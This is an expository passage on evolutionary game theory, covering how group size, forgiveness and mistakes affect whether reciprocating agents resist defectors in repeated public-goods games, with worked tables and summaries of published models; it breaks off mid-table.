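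More forgiveness can therefore make a population safer. Take residents that fail to return cooperation once in a hundred times, again in groups of three and in an endless game. If they forgive 10 per cent of defections, defectors earn more than they do. At 30 per cent, residents average 0.75 per round against the defector's 0.60. The safe range runs from about 16 per cent to about 46 per cent, whereas perfect reciprocators could choose anything below 50. A designer who knows only that too much forgiveness is dangerous would turn q down, and in this case might turn it down past the lower limit. (How quickly groups recover, and whether gentler rules than unanimity do better, is a separate matter.)

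### When the benefit grows with the group

So far b and c have stayed the same as groups grew, so each contribution is divided among more members. Sadhukhan and colleagues also consider the case where b/(nc) stays fixed. The total benefit b then grows in proportion to n, and one act of cooperation is worth the same to each member in a group of any size.

At b/(nc) = 0.75, cooperation brings each member three quarters of what it costs the cooperator. For a pair this is the running example, with b = 3 and c = 2. For larger groups in a very long game the same two conditions now give:

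| Group size n | b/c | Largest q (with p = 1) | Largest 1 − p (with q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Both limits rise with group size, and the large difference between them has almost disappeared. A cooperator's net cost is still a quarter of c, but full cooperation in a group of twenty is now worth 14c per member per round. A defector can collect only slightly more than that in its one good round, so a resident needs very little cooperation in later rounds to earn more in total. Even residents that nearly always fail to reciprocate overtake the defector in the second round. The test is therefore easy to pass. With p = 0.05 and q = 0, a group of twenty would keep defectors out, though its members would cooperate once and then almost never again.

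Whether larger groups tolerate more or less imperfection thus depends on the good they share. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (McAvoy, Allen and Nowak, 2019) gives examples of both rival and non-rival goods. A fixed amount of donated blood is rival because what one recipient uses is not available to another, so more recipients means less for each. Open-source software, a published scientific finding and a clean park are usually non-rival because one person's use does not reduce what others get, and the producer's cost is the same however many people benefit. McAvoy and colleagues point out that in a population where everybody has the same number of partners, the difference amounts to rescaling the benefit or the cost. The difference matters here when we compare groups of different sizes, because b has to be rescaled by a different amount for each.

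Spare capacity on a rate-limited service is closer to the donated blood. If one assistant makes a thousand fewer requests, the others can make about a thousand more between them, however many there are, so the shrinking limits in the first table apply. If an assistant instead works on something that all the others can use in full, such as a correction to a shared database, larger groups may be able to tolerate more free riding and more mistakes.

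Many goods fall between these cases. *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* (Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that needs 50 litres of blood after an attack. Every litre helps until the hospital has 50, and further donations add nothing. To add such a ceiling to a simple version of the model, suppose that b/(nc) is 0.75 for groups of up to four, so that b reaches 3c, and that b stays at 3c for larger groups. The limits on forgiveness and non-reciprocity rise to a peak of 0.89 and 0.88 at n = 4, where b reaches its ceiling, then fall to 0.74 and 0.65 at n = 10 and to 0.70 and 0.58 at n = 20.

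Experiments with people show that the type of good can reverse the effect of group size on cooperation, though they don't measure the limits on forgiveness or unreliability. Barcelo and Capraro recruited Americans online to play a single round, so reciprocity could play no part. In their prisoner's dilemma, with a fixed benefit of 30 cents and cost of 10 cents, 41 per cent of players cooperated in pairs and 26 per cent in groups of eleven. In their public goods game, each player had 10 cents, and each cent contributed returned half a cent to every member, whatever the group's size. The average contribution rose from 3.9 cents in groups of four to 6.9 cents in groups of forty, and the share of players who gave nothing fell from 48 to 21 per cent.

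The evidence is less settled for goods whose benefit stops growing after a certain number of people cooperate. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect*, tested such a good and expected cooperation to rise with group size and then fall. Pereda and colleagues report that cooperation in that experiment peaked in groups of fifteen, rather than the predicted ten. Their own experiment did not reproduce the peak. The same people played in groups of different sizes, from forty down to five, without learning any results until the end, and the benefit levelled off at either ten or twenty cooperators. Among the 107 people who finished, about half defected every time, cooperation was more common in larger groups, and the position of the ceiling made no detectable difference.

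## How many defectors a forgiving population can absorb

The limits on forgiveness and unreliability apply when defectors are so rare that two almost never share a group. A population can resist a single defector and still lose to several that arrive together, so the largest share of defectors that residents can outperform also matters.

### The tolerated share

Suppose a share x of a very large population always defects, and the rest, the residents, reciprocate perfectly (p = 1) and forgive with probability q. Groups of n form at random and play for a very long time under the unanimity rule. To see which strategy earns more, we compare the payoffs of a resident and a defector who each have the same n − 1 group-mates.

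If at least one of a player's group-mates is a defector, the resident group-mates cooperate with probability q, whether that player is a resident or a defector. A resident therefore receives as much from its group-mates as a defector would, but it loses h whenever it forgives, so it earns qh less per round on average.

If all the group-mates are residents, a resident earns b − c per round, while a defector in the same position earns q(n − 1)g, which equals q(b − c + h). The resident therefore earns (b − c)(1 − q) − qh more per round than the defector.

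In both cases the resident loses qh by forgiving, and in a group without defectors it also gains (b − c)(1 − q). The chance that all its group-mates are residents is (1 − x)^(n−1). The two strategies earn the same at the share x* for which

**(1 − x*)^(n−1) = qh / ((b − c)(1 − q)).**

Below x*, defectors earn less than residents and their share shrinks. Above it they earn more, and they keep spreading until no residents remain. With b = 3 and c = 2, the tolerated shares are:

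| Forgiveness q | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 77% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 67% | 48% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 50% | 32% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 35% | 19% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 18% | 6% | none |

When agents play in pairs, those that forgive one defection in five can outperform defectors even when seven out of eight agents defect. In groups of twenty, the same agents lose once defectors make up more than 4 per cent of the population, and in groups of a hundred, once they make up more than 0.7 per cent. Perfect reciprocators have an advantage only in groups with no defectors, and such groups quickly become rare as group size increases. When 5 per cent of agents defect, a reciprocator has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding defectors in a pair, but only a 38 per cent chance in a group of twenty.

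Residents can therefore be evolutionarily stable and still lose to a small cluster of defectors. In groups of twenty, residents with q = 0.3 are below the rare-invader limit of 0.35. A lone defector in a very large population earns 0.86 per round, while residents earn 1. But if 2 per cent of the population defects (20 agents in 1,000), about a third of residents have at least one defector in their group. Residents then average 0.76 per round and defectors 0.84. Stability requires only that defectors fail when their share is small enough, which here means below 1.2 per cent.

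Even when everybody can use the good in full, the tolerated share of defectors falls as groups get larger. If b grows with the group so that b/(nc) stays at 0.75, the limit on forgiveness against a rare defector rises with group size, but at q = 0.2 the tolerated share is 88 per cent in pairs, 78 per cent in threes and 25 per cent in groups of twenty. Cooperation in a defector-free group is worth much more in this version, but such groups are just as rare.

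Shorter games reduce the tolerated share because a defector always gains from the opening round. A game with continuation probability δ gives the same x* as an endless game in which residents forgive with the higher probability 1 − δ(1 − q). Strict tit-for-tat in a ten-round game therefore tolerates the same share of defectors as a strategy with q = 0.1 in an endless game, which is 67 per cent in groups of three. At q = 0.2, ten-round games lower the tolerated shares from 88, 50, 32 and 4 per cent to 81, 38, 21 and 2 per cent.

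Residents that sometimes fail to reciprocate fit the same argument. In the previous section's notation, they outperform a rare defector if (b − c)·δ(p − q)Y is greater than hA. Only the left side depends on having a defector-free group, so

(1 − x*)^(n−1) = hA / ((b − c)·δ(p − q)Y).

In ten-round games between groups of three, residents with (p, q) = (1, 0.2) tolerate 38 per cent defectors, and residents with (0.9, 0) tolerate 37 per cent. Residents with (0.9, 0.1) also keep out a rare defector but tolerate only 10 per cent.

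All these shares assume that agents are grouped at random. Defectors do less damage if they mostly end up together, since they affect fewer groups, and more if they are spread evenly. If 5 per cent of agents are defectors and each group of twenty contains one, reciprocity is not worthwhile in any group.

### Taking over by luck

In a finite population, defectors can exceed the tolerated share by chance, even if they start as a single agent. *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) proposed the two-part test that Sadhukhan and colleagues use for such populations.

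The test uses the Moran process, a standard model of a population of constant size N. At each step one agent reproduces, and its copy replaces an agent drawn at random. An agent's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness, 1 − w + w × payoff, where w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection. When w is close to 0, payoffs have little effect on who reproduces, and the population changes mostly by chance.

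Sooner or later a newcomer's descendants either die out or replace everybody. Let φ₁ be a resident's fitness divided by a defector's when there is one defector, φ₂ the same ratio when there are two, and so on. The defector's fixation probability is then

ρ = 1 / (1 + φ₁ + φ₁φ₂ + … + φ₁φ₂⋯φ_(N−1)).

If the two strategies are equally fit at every stage, all the ratios are 1 and ρ = 1/N. Selection opposes invasion if a single defector is less fit than the residents (the first condition), and opposes replacement if ρ is below 1/N (the second).

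Whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable can depend on population size alone. Nowak and colleagues give an example of two strategies, A and B, that are each stable against the other in an infinite population. Under their test for finite populations, only B is stable in populations of up to 12 agents, both are stable from 13 to 52, and only A is stable from 53 upwards. They conclude that the traditional test, which assumes an infinite population, is necessary but not sufficient for stability in large finite populations, and neither necessary nor sufficient in small ones.

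Kurokawa and Ihara (2009), in *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, took this approach from pairs to larger groups. Let rᵢ be what a resident earns when i of its group-mates are residents, and dᵢ what a defector earns in the same seat. For a large population under weak selection, the two conditions become

1. r_(n−1) > d_(n−1), and
2. the sum of (i + 1)(rᵢ − dᵢ), for i from 0 to n − 1, is greater than 0.

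The first is the usual comparison with a rare defector. The second covers groups of every composition, because defectors that take over pass through every share of the population, from almost none to almost all. Groups with more residents get more weight. In a group of three, the weights are 1, 2 and 3 for zero, one and two resident group-mates.

For perfect reciprocators in a very long game, rᵢ − dᵢ is −qh in every group except the defector-free one, where it is (b − c)(1 − q) − qh. That group has weight n out of a total of n(n + 1)/2, a fraction of 2/(n + 1). The second condition is therefore

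(b − c)(1 − q) × 2/(n + 1) > qh,

which rearranges to

**q < (b − c) / ((n − 1)(g + h/2)).**

Without the factor 2/(n + 1), the inequality would be the rare-invader condition. The factor is at most 2/3, so opposing replacement is always the harder part of the test for these residents. It is equivalent to requiring a minimum tolerated share. The next table gives this minimum and the limits on each failing by itself, again for b = 3, c = 2 and very long games.

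| Group size n | Largest q, rare defector | Largest q, replacement | Largest 1 − p, replacement | Tolerated share required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 12% |

The 33 per cent figure for pairs is an instance of the one-third law, which Nowak and colleagues derived for any two strategies that are each the best reply to themselves. Under weak selection in a large population of size N, a newcomer's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N if it starts to earn more than the residents before its share reaches one third.

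Under the replacement test, perfect reciprocators' limit on forgiveness falls roughly as 1/n at these payoffs, instead of levelling off at about a third. It is 5 per cent in groups of twenty and 1 per cent in groups of a hundred. Strict tit-for-tat also needs longer games, with more than twenty rounds in groups of twenty instead of three.

### Small populations

Sadhukhan and colleagues consider groups of three in populations of 6, 10, 100 and 1,000. For perfect reciprocators with b = 3 and c = 2 in a very long game, the first condition is q < (N − 3)/(2N − 2). Under weak selection the second is q < (N − 3)/(3N − 1). These give the following limits, with the corresponding limit on non-reciprocity in the last column:

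| Population size N | Largest q, invasion | Largest q, replacement | Largest 1 − p, replacement (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Tolerance rises with population size, but most of the increase comes before the population reaches 100. Small populations tolerate less because a lone defector is grouped only with residents, while the residents are often grouped with the defector. In a population of six, each resident draws its two group-mates from four other residents and the defector, so it gets the defector 40 per cent of the time. If the population is a single group of three, the residents are always with the defector, and it earns more than they do even if they never forgive.

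### How much weight to give the stricter test

A population that fails the second condition may still be in little danger. In a population of 1,000, a defector could have a slightly better than neutral chance of taking over and still fail 998 times out of 1,000. The failure matters more if new defectors keep arriving, since each one has another chance to take over.

The limits above also assume weak selection, and stronger selection can reverse the result. In a population of 1,000 playing in groups of three, residents with p = 1 and q = 0.4 fail the replacement test when selection is very weak. But if agents compare their average payoffs per round and copy each other by the rule in the first section, with β = 1, a lone defector's chance of taking over falls below one in a billion. Defectors would have to reach 18 per cent of the population before they earned more than the residents, and until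 then copying is more likely to reduce their number than increase it at almost every step.

Nowak and colleagues prove more generally that if residents do strictly better against themselves than a newcomer does against them, the newcomer's chance of taking over approaches zero as the population grows, provided the payoffs and the strength of selection stay fixed. So when agents in a large population respond strongly to payoffs, the tolerated share is a better guide to their safety than the weak-selection limit. The weak-selection limit is more relevant when payoffs have little influence on agents' choice of strategy.

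### Replacing defectors

Always-defect is stable too, so a population that has lost its cooperators may not get them back. The finite-population test also applies to this case, in which a single reciprocator enters a population of defectors.

In two-player games, Nowak and colleagues found that selection can favour tit-for-tat replacing always-defect, even when only one agent starts out playing tit-for-tat. With Axelrod's payoffs and weak selection, this requires games that last more than 10.5 rounds on average in a population of three, 6.75 in a population of four, and 3 in a very large one. When selection is stronger, reciprocators do best in populations of intermediate size, because helping a partner in a very small population means helping a large share of the competition, while in a very large one reciprocators lose for too long while they are rare.

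Larger groups make it much harder for reciprocators to replace defectors. With b = 3 and c = 2 in a large population under weak selection, selection favours strict tit-for-tat replacing always-defect if the game lasts more than 2.5 rounds in pairs, 7 in groups of three and about 390 in groups of twenty. While reciprocators are still rare, one in a group of twenty almost never has nineteen others like itself. Without them, it loses payoff by cooperating in the first round and gets no lasting cooperation in return.

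One remedy would be for reciprocators to cooperate even when fewer members of their group do. In *Generous cooperators can outperform non-generous cooperators when replacing a population of defectors*, Kurokawa, Wakano and Ihara (2010) found that reciprocators that tolerate some defection can be more likely than intolerant ones to take over from defectors. They also worked out which level of tolerance gives the best chance. In *Evolution of Groupwise Cooperation*, Kurokawa, Wakano and Ihara (2018) describe a trade-off in which less generous reciprocators withdraw sooner from groups with defectors, while more generous ones are better at keeping cooperation going when a few defectors are present.

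Generosity here means a lower threshold for cooperating, as in Joshi's lenient versions of tit-for-tat, not forgiving at random with probability q. Under the unanimity rule, random forgiveness only makes it harder for perfect reciprocators to replace defectors, because it lowers the reciprocators' payoff in every group with a defector and never leads to lasting cooperation there. A lower threshold lets reciprocators sustain cooperation in groups with enough reciprocators to make it worthwhile.

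Suppose groups have ten members, and one act of cooperation gives each other member g = 1.5 and leaves the cooperator worse off by a net h = 0.5. In a large population under weak selection, selection favours strict reciprocators replacing defectors if the game lasts more than 3.1 rounds. For reciprocators that need only six of the nine others to cooperate, the threshold is 1.9 rounds. *Evolution of Groupwise Cooperation* also ranks the six-of-nine rule first for groups of ten, ahead of the rules that require five and seven.

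In this model, a rule that tolerates one defector does better than the strict rule only if (n − 3)g > 2h, so it never does in groups of three. If b = 3 and c = 2 in groups of ten, g is 0.3 and h is 1.7. Selection then favours strict reciprocators only in games of more than about 95 rounds, and it does not favour more tolerant ones however long the game lasts. Each act of cooperation brings the others too little to make up for the loss from cooperating alongside a defector.

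The outcome also depends on how the benefit grows with the number of cooperators. In the 2018 paper, Kurokawa and colleagues allowed a much wider set of reactive rules. They found that the earlier results still held if the game had enough rounds and each extra cooperator added the same benefit. With non-linear payoffs, the rule most likely to take over was sometimes one they call paradoxical, which cooperates when few of the others do but in some cases defects when more do.

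The threshold that helps reciprocators spread may also stop them from eliminating defectors. In the example with g = 1.5 and h = 0.5, a single defector grouped with nine six-of-nine reciprocators still receives their cooperation in every round. In a very large population playing very long games, defectors would therefore settle at about 11 per cent, and everyone would earn about 11.4 per round, compared with 13 under full cooperation.

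Only the strict threshold, which requires all the others to cooperate, keeps defectors out, and even that protection can weaken. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) proves that this rule is neutrally stable, which means that no newcomer does better against it but some do equally well. If nobody makes a mistake that would reveal how tolerant reciprocators differ from strict ones, the tolerant ones can therefore become common by chance, as always-cooperate can among tit-for-tat players.

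## Recovering from mistakes, and other ways of reacting to a group

A population that keeps defectors out may still cooperate very little, and it may never get back to cooperating after a mistake.

In a very long game with groups of three, b = 2.25 and c = 1, residents who never forgive and return cooperation only one time in five (p = 0.2, q = 0) barely pass the always-defect test. They earn about 1.51, compared with 1.50 for a lone defector, but each resident cooperates only about 1.2 times in the whole game.

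Strict tit-for-tat has a different weakness, which is that it recovers poorly from mistakes. Under the unanimity rule it keeps defectors out, and it cooperates fully until an agent slips. If each agent slips once in a hundred moves, the first slip comes after about 34 rounds on average in a group of three and after five or six in a group of twenty. Cooperation then collapses, and only a chance run of further slips can restore it. Always-cooperate recovers from any slip at once but has no defence against defectors. A group rule therefore has to resist defectors, sustain cooperation and recover from mistakes, and doing well at one of these doesn't guarantee doing well at the others.

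### Forgiving all at once

Suppose residents always return cooperation (p = 1), forgive with probability q and follow the unanimity rule, and one of them defects by mistake. In the next round that member cooperates, because it saw everyone else cooperate, and each of the other n − 1 members forgives with probability q. If they all forgive, the group has recovered. If two or more don't, every member now sees at least one defection, and full cooperation returns only when all n forgive in the same round. This has probability q^n per round, so recovery takes roughly 1/q^n rounds in a large group.

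In a very long game with b = 3 and c = 2, perfect reciprocators in groups of twenty can forgive up to 35 per cent of the time without letting a rare defector invade. At that rate, a group needs more than a billion rounds to recover from one mistake. To recover within a hundred rounds, its members would have to forgive about 79 per cent of the time, which is far above the limit.

Residents of a large group can forgive without losing much to defectors, for the same reason that forgiveness does little to restore cooperation there. When one resident forgives, the others do not respond, because they still see somebody defecting. A lone defector therefore gets only q from each resident, and residents trying to recover from a slip get no further than that.

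### Reacting in proportion

Under the proportional rule, an agent responds to partial cooperation with partial cooperation. Adding forgiveness q to it gives

chance of cooperating = q + (1 − q) × (share of the others who cooperated).

An agent following this rule always cooperates if all the others did, and cooperates with probability q if none did. In general, its chance of defecting is (1 − q) times the share of the others who defected. Adding these chances over the group shows that the expected number of defections is multiplied by 1 − q each round. Whatever the group size, a single slip leads to 1/q defections on average, counting the slip itself, and the average time to recover is at most 1/q rounds.

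The drawback is that residents also respond to one another when a defector is present. If a lone defector joins n − 1 residents, each resident's long-run rate of cooperation y satisfies y = q + (1 − q)y(n − 2)/(n − 1), which gives

y = q(n − 1) / (1 + q(n − 2)).

In a group of twenty, residents who forgive only 3 per cent of the time cooperate 37 per cent of the time alongside a defector. When one resident forgives, a few others respond by cooperating, more respond to them, and the defector benefits from all of this cooperation. For residents to earn more than the defector, (n − 1)gy must be less than b − c. The table compares the two rules for perfect reciprocators with b = 3 and c = 2 in a very long game. The recovery times are averages after a single slip, with q at its limit.

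| Group size n | Unanimity: largest q | Unanimity: rounds to recover | Proportional: largest q | Proportional: rounds to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 4.8 | 0.33 | at most 3 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 19 | 0.21 | at most 5 |
| 20 | 0.35 | over a billion | 0.03 | at most 36 |

So a designer can choose a rule that allows a lot of forgiveness but hardly ever recovers in a large group, or one that recovers quickly but allows very little forgiveness. In groups of three and four, the proportional rule looks like the better choice because the forgiveness it allows does more good, even though it allows less of it.

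The proportional rule also makes the two failings equally harmful again, as they are in pairs. If agents return full cooperation with probability p instead of always, residents earn more than a rare defector when

**δ(p − q) > h / (g + h(n − 2)/(n − 1)).**

Under the proportional rule, only the sum (1 − p) + q matters, and the table's fourth column gives its limits for a very long game. Combinations of p and q that fail under the unanimity rule can therefore succeed. For example, residents in groups of three with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 lose to a defector in a hundred-round game under the unanimity rule. Under the proportional rule, the sum is 0.2, well below the limit of 0.33, and in a very long game the residents earn 0.5 per round while the defector earns 0.33.

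In large groups, this requires much longer games. In groups of twenty, strict tit-for-tat needs a game of only about three rounds under the unanimity rule, but more than 36 under the proportional rule.

### How much control one player has

The forgiving proportional rule is one of the generous zero-determinant strategies, which Hilbe and colleagues studied in the 2015 paper that defines proportional tit-for-tat. A player using a zero-determinant strategy fixes a linear relation between its own long-run payoff and the average payoff of its group-mates, whatever they do. For a generous strategy, the line passes through the point where everyone earns b − c, the payoff for full cooperation. If the player falls short of b − c by some amount, its group-mates fall short by s times that amount on average, where the slope s is between 0 and 1. Strict proportional tit-for-tat has s = 1, so the player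 loses as much as its group-mates do on average. A strategy with a lower slope is more generous because the player bears more of the loss itself.

A short calculation shows how generous residents can be. Suppose one newcomer joins n − 1 residents. Let R be a resident's shortfall from b − c, and M the newcomer's. A resident's group-mates are the newcomer and n − 2 other residents, so

(M + (n − 2)R) / (n − 1) = sR, and therefore M = ((n − 1)s − (n − 2))R.

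The newcomer falls short whenever the residents do if the factor in front of R is positive, which requires

**s > 1 − 1/(n − 1).**

Hilbe and colleagues give this as the condition for resisting always-defect, but the calculation doesn't depend on the newcomer's strategy. In a very long game, therefore, no other strategy can earn more than b − c against such residents either. The minimum slope is 0.5 in groups of three, 0.67 in groups of four and 0.95 in groups of twenty. For the forgiving proportional rule, s = (b − c − gq)/(b − c + hq), and the condition gives the same limits on q as before.

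In their simulations, Hilbe and colleagues let 100 agents copy one another's strategies, with b = 2 and c = 1. The generous strategy had a slope of 0.8, which is above the minimum for groups of four but below the minimum for groups of eight (0.86). In groups of four, generous players could not spread when the only other strategy was always-defect. They took over when the simulation also included either strict proportional tit-for-tat or an extortionate strategy. Extortionate players cooperate just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the others, but always earn more than they do. Players using either of these added strategies displaced the defectors, and generous players then displaced them. When always-cooperate was also included, the population cycled between cooperation and defection. In groups of eight, only defectors and extortionate players spread. Generous players were the most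 common type only in groups of fewer than six, which matches the theory, since a slope of 0.8 is not enough in groups of six or more.

These results cover five strategies, and a different slope would move the cut-off. But cooperation also fell with group size when newcomers could use any rule based on the last round, including the agent's own move. With b = 2.4 and c = 1, average payoffs were close to the maximum of 1.4 in small groups and dropped in larger ones.

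In another of their simulations, one player kept the same strategy while the others in its group tried alternatives and tended to keep those that scored well. In small groups, a player that reciprocated led the others towards cooperation. In groups of eight, the fixed player's strategy had little effect on the mix of strategies the others ended up with, except that they turned to defection if it always cooperated.

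### Tolerating a fixed number of defections

A lower threshold, as in Joshi's lenient versions of tit-for-tat, deals with slips without relying on chance. Boyd and Richerson studied the same kind of rule in 1988 and, according to Sadhukhan and colleagues, found that reciprocity becomes harder to establish as groups grow. If agents in a group of n cooperate whenever at least n − 2 of the others did in the previous round, everyone continues to cooperate after a single slip. In groups of twenty where each agent slips once in a hundred moves, cooperation breaks down about every 59 rounds, compared with every five or six under the strictest threshold.

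But Joshi found that a threshold this lenient cannot keep always-defect out. If agents know only how many members cooperated last round, they can't tell whether the one defection they see each round comes from different members slipping or from the same member defecting every time. A threshold that tolerates one slip per round therefore also tolerates one permanent defector. To treat the two differently, agents need some other way of agreeing when to restart, or a longer memory.

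### Restarting together

All-or-none agents cooperate if everybody did the same thing in the last round, whether that was cooperating or defecting, and defect otherwise. After a slip, they all defect once. They have then all done the same thing, so they all cooperate in the round after that. Recovery takes two rounds in a group of any size. It needs no luck, because every member sees the same outcome and draws the same conclusion from it. (The rule is not reactive in the sense used so far, since an agent has to take its own last move into account.)

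A lone defector can exploit each restart. It earns (n − 1)g in every second round and nothing in between, so residents outperform it only if b − c is more than half of (n − 1)g. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, extend the rule to agents that restart only after k rounds in a row in which all members acted alike. They prove that no strategy can do better against these agents, in a very long game with rare slips, if

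k ≥ h/(b − c).

The net cost h is always less than c, so remembering k rounds is enough for groups of every size if k is at least c/(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 2, for example, two rounds are enough.

Agents in two-player games can resist defectors without this extra memory. The 2017 paper points out that a reciprocator that forgives with probability 1/(k + 1) withholds cooperation from a defector for k rounds on average, and resists always-defect under the same condition as an all-or-none player. Unlike that reciprocator, all-or-none players exploit unconditional cooperators after a slip, which stops those cooperators from spreading by drift. The paper also reports an exhaustive search of the 65,536 deterministic two-player rules that use the last two rounds, with slips in 1% of moves. Eleven were stable and cooperative, and all eleven were equivalent to an all-or-none rule or a delayed version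 of one.

The one-round version can also evolve in groups. Pinheiro and colleagues simulated groups of two to ten that played 25 rounds on average, with slips in 5 per cent of moves. Under the prevailing rules, players cooperated if everyone or no one had cooperated in the previous round, and mostly defected otherwise. When more than one move in ten was a slip, they also tolerated a few exceptions to unanimity. Larger groups had an advantage in this model, however, because each contribution was worth 0.85 of its cost to every member regardless of group size. When Hilbe and colleagues held the total benefit fixed in their 2015 simulations, the population spent over 20 per cent of its time near the all-or-none rule in groups of fewer than five, but only 12 per cent in groups of seven.

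The stability condition also assumes that slips are rare, but they are more frequent in a large group because more members can slip. The next table gives payoffs per round in a very long game with b = 3 and c = 2, when residents slip once in a hundred moves and the lone defector never slips. Because b − c is 1, a resident's payoff also equals the share of rounds in which it cooperates.

| Residents' rule | n = 3: resident | n = 3: defector | n = 20: resident | n = 20: defector |
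|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, q = 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Proportional, q = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 2.28 |
| Proportional, q = 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| All-or-none, two rounds | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| All-or-none, three rounds | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

In groups of three, all five rules keep the defector out, and three of them sustain cooperation more than 90 per cent of the time. In groups of twenty, only two do, both narrowly, and residents then cooperate little more than half the time. At this rate of slips, no value of q makes the unanimity rule work in groups of twenty. The proportional rule fails at that size for any q once agents slip more than about 1.4 per cent of the time.

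### Remembering more rounds

An agent that remembers several rounds can treat one slip more leniently than a long run of defections. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, worked out how much more leniently for pairs in an infinitely repeated donation game. They consider agents that count how often the other player defected in the last m rounds. Such an agent can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium if it always cooperates when the count is zero and, when the count is k, cooperates with probability at most

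1 − (k/m)(h/g).

In the running example, h/g is 1/3. An agent that remembers one round can forgive a defection at most 67 per cent of the time. An agent that remembers three rounds can cooperate 89 per cent of the time after one defection, 78 per cent after two and 67 per cent after three. A permanent defector therefore does no better against the agent with the longer memory, but a player that slips once is forgiven more often.

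The milder response lasts longer, though. A single defection stays in memory for m rounds and lowers the chance of cooperation by h/(mg) in each of them. The total reduction is h/g for any m, just enough to cancel the h that the player saved by defecting. With a longer memory, an agent that defects by mistake therefore has a steadier partner but loses the same amount in total.

Longer memory also affects how easily cooperation evolves. Glynatsi and colleagues found that as memory grows, partner strategies, which sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, make up a larger share of all possible strategies relative to stable defecting ones. A random new strategy is then more likely to be close to a cooperative one. They cite a similar result by Stewart and Plotkin for robust strategies. In Glynatsi and colleagues' evolutionary simulations, cooperation rose with memory length when agents could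 respond to the order of past moves, and rose much less when agents could only count them. Their formula covers two players. In a larger group, counting defections without knowing who committed them would still have some of the threshold rule's problem, because twenty members who each occasionally defect by mistake can produce the same count as one persistent defector.

### Keeping a record of each member

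Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, designed a strategy that keeps track of each member separately. They call a strategy a friendly rival if its users cooperate fully with one another and no co-player ever earns more than they do in the long run, as long as slips are very rare. Theirs uses the last 2n − 1 rounds and follows five rules:

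- Cooperate if everyone cooperated in the last round.
- Accept punishment: if no one has defected more often than you since the last round of full cooperation, cooperate.
- Punish: if someone has defected more often than you since then, defect.
- Recover: if there is no round of full cooperation in memory, cooperate when all members but one cooperated in the last round.
- Defect in all other cases.

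The first three apply only while the members' numbers of defections in memory differ by less than n.

Suppose X defects by mistake in a group of three with b = 3 and c = 2. X earns 2 in that round, and Y and Z earn nothing. In the next round X cooperates while Y and Z defect, so X loses 1 and the others gain 1 each. Everyone has now defected once and earned 1 in total, and all three go back to cooperating. Under the one-round all-or-none rule, X would have earned 2 over the two rounds and the others nothing.

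In a very long game with very rare slips, friendly rivals earn at least as much as any defector in their own group, and far more in groups without a defector. They therefore outperform defectors whatever their share of the population, as strict tit-for-tat does when nobody slips, and they can also recover when somebody does. Murase and Baek found that when players slipped once in 10,000 moves, pairs of friendly rivals cooperated fully 99.9 per cent of the time, groups of three 99.7 per cent and groups of four 97.8 per cent.

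Each agent must remember the last five rounds in a group of three, and the last 39 in a group of twenty. It must also know who defected, whereas the agents in Willis and colleagues' games learn only how many cooperated. If a group falls into full defection, it recovers only when n − 1 members cooperate by mistake in the same round. The unanimity rule has the same problem, though it arises less often here. Murase and Baek suggest that any fixed rate of mistakes may limit how large the group can be.

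The paper's evidence that the strategy resists newcomers is also weaker for groups than for pairs. The paper proves that no newcomer has a better than neutral chance of taking over in two-player games. It has no such proof for three players, and it describes a kind of newcomer that might succeed. This newcomer cooperates fully with its own kind, and with residents when it is the only newcomer in the group, but in a group of two newcomers and one resident, cooperation breaks down and everyone earns nothing. In a test of five million random newcomers with the same memory length, in a population of ten, none did better than a neutral one.

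### When one partner's behaviour affects another

These rules all assume that an agent responds to the group or partner it is dealing with. An agent with several partners may confuse them, or may treat one badly because another has just defected. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) call this crosstalk in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*. In their model, each player plays separate two-player games with several others and remembers how to treat each of them. On each move, the player has a chance γ of using its response to its most recent partner instead of the current one.

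Crosstalk makes pairs behave somewhat like groups, because one partner's defection can hurt others who did nothing wrong. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a single defector eventually ends all cooperation, however rare crosstalk is. Forgiving players can contain the damage. If sixteen players all play with each other, with g = 3 and h = 1, those who forgive a third of defections earn more than a lone defector as long as the crosstalk rate γ is below 0.41. If they play only with their two neighbours on a circle, the limit rises to 0.85, because a player's most recent partner is then often the current one.

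Reiter and colleagues distinguish between the most forgiveness cooperators can show while still resisting a defector and the amount that gives them the greatest advantage over it. The next table comes from solving their payoff equations for the same sixteen players, with everyone playing everyone else.

| Crosstalk γ | Largest q that resists a defector | q with the greatest advantage | Payoff advantage at that q |
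|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0 | 1.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 1.26 |
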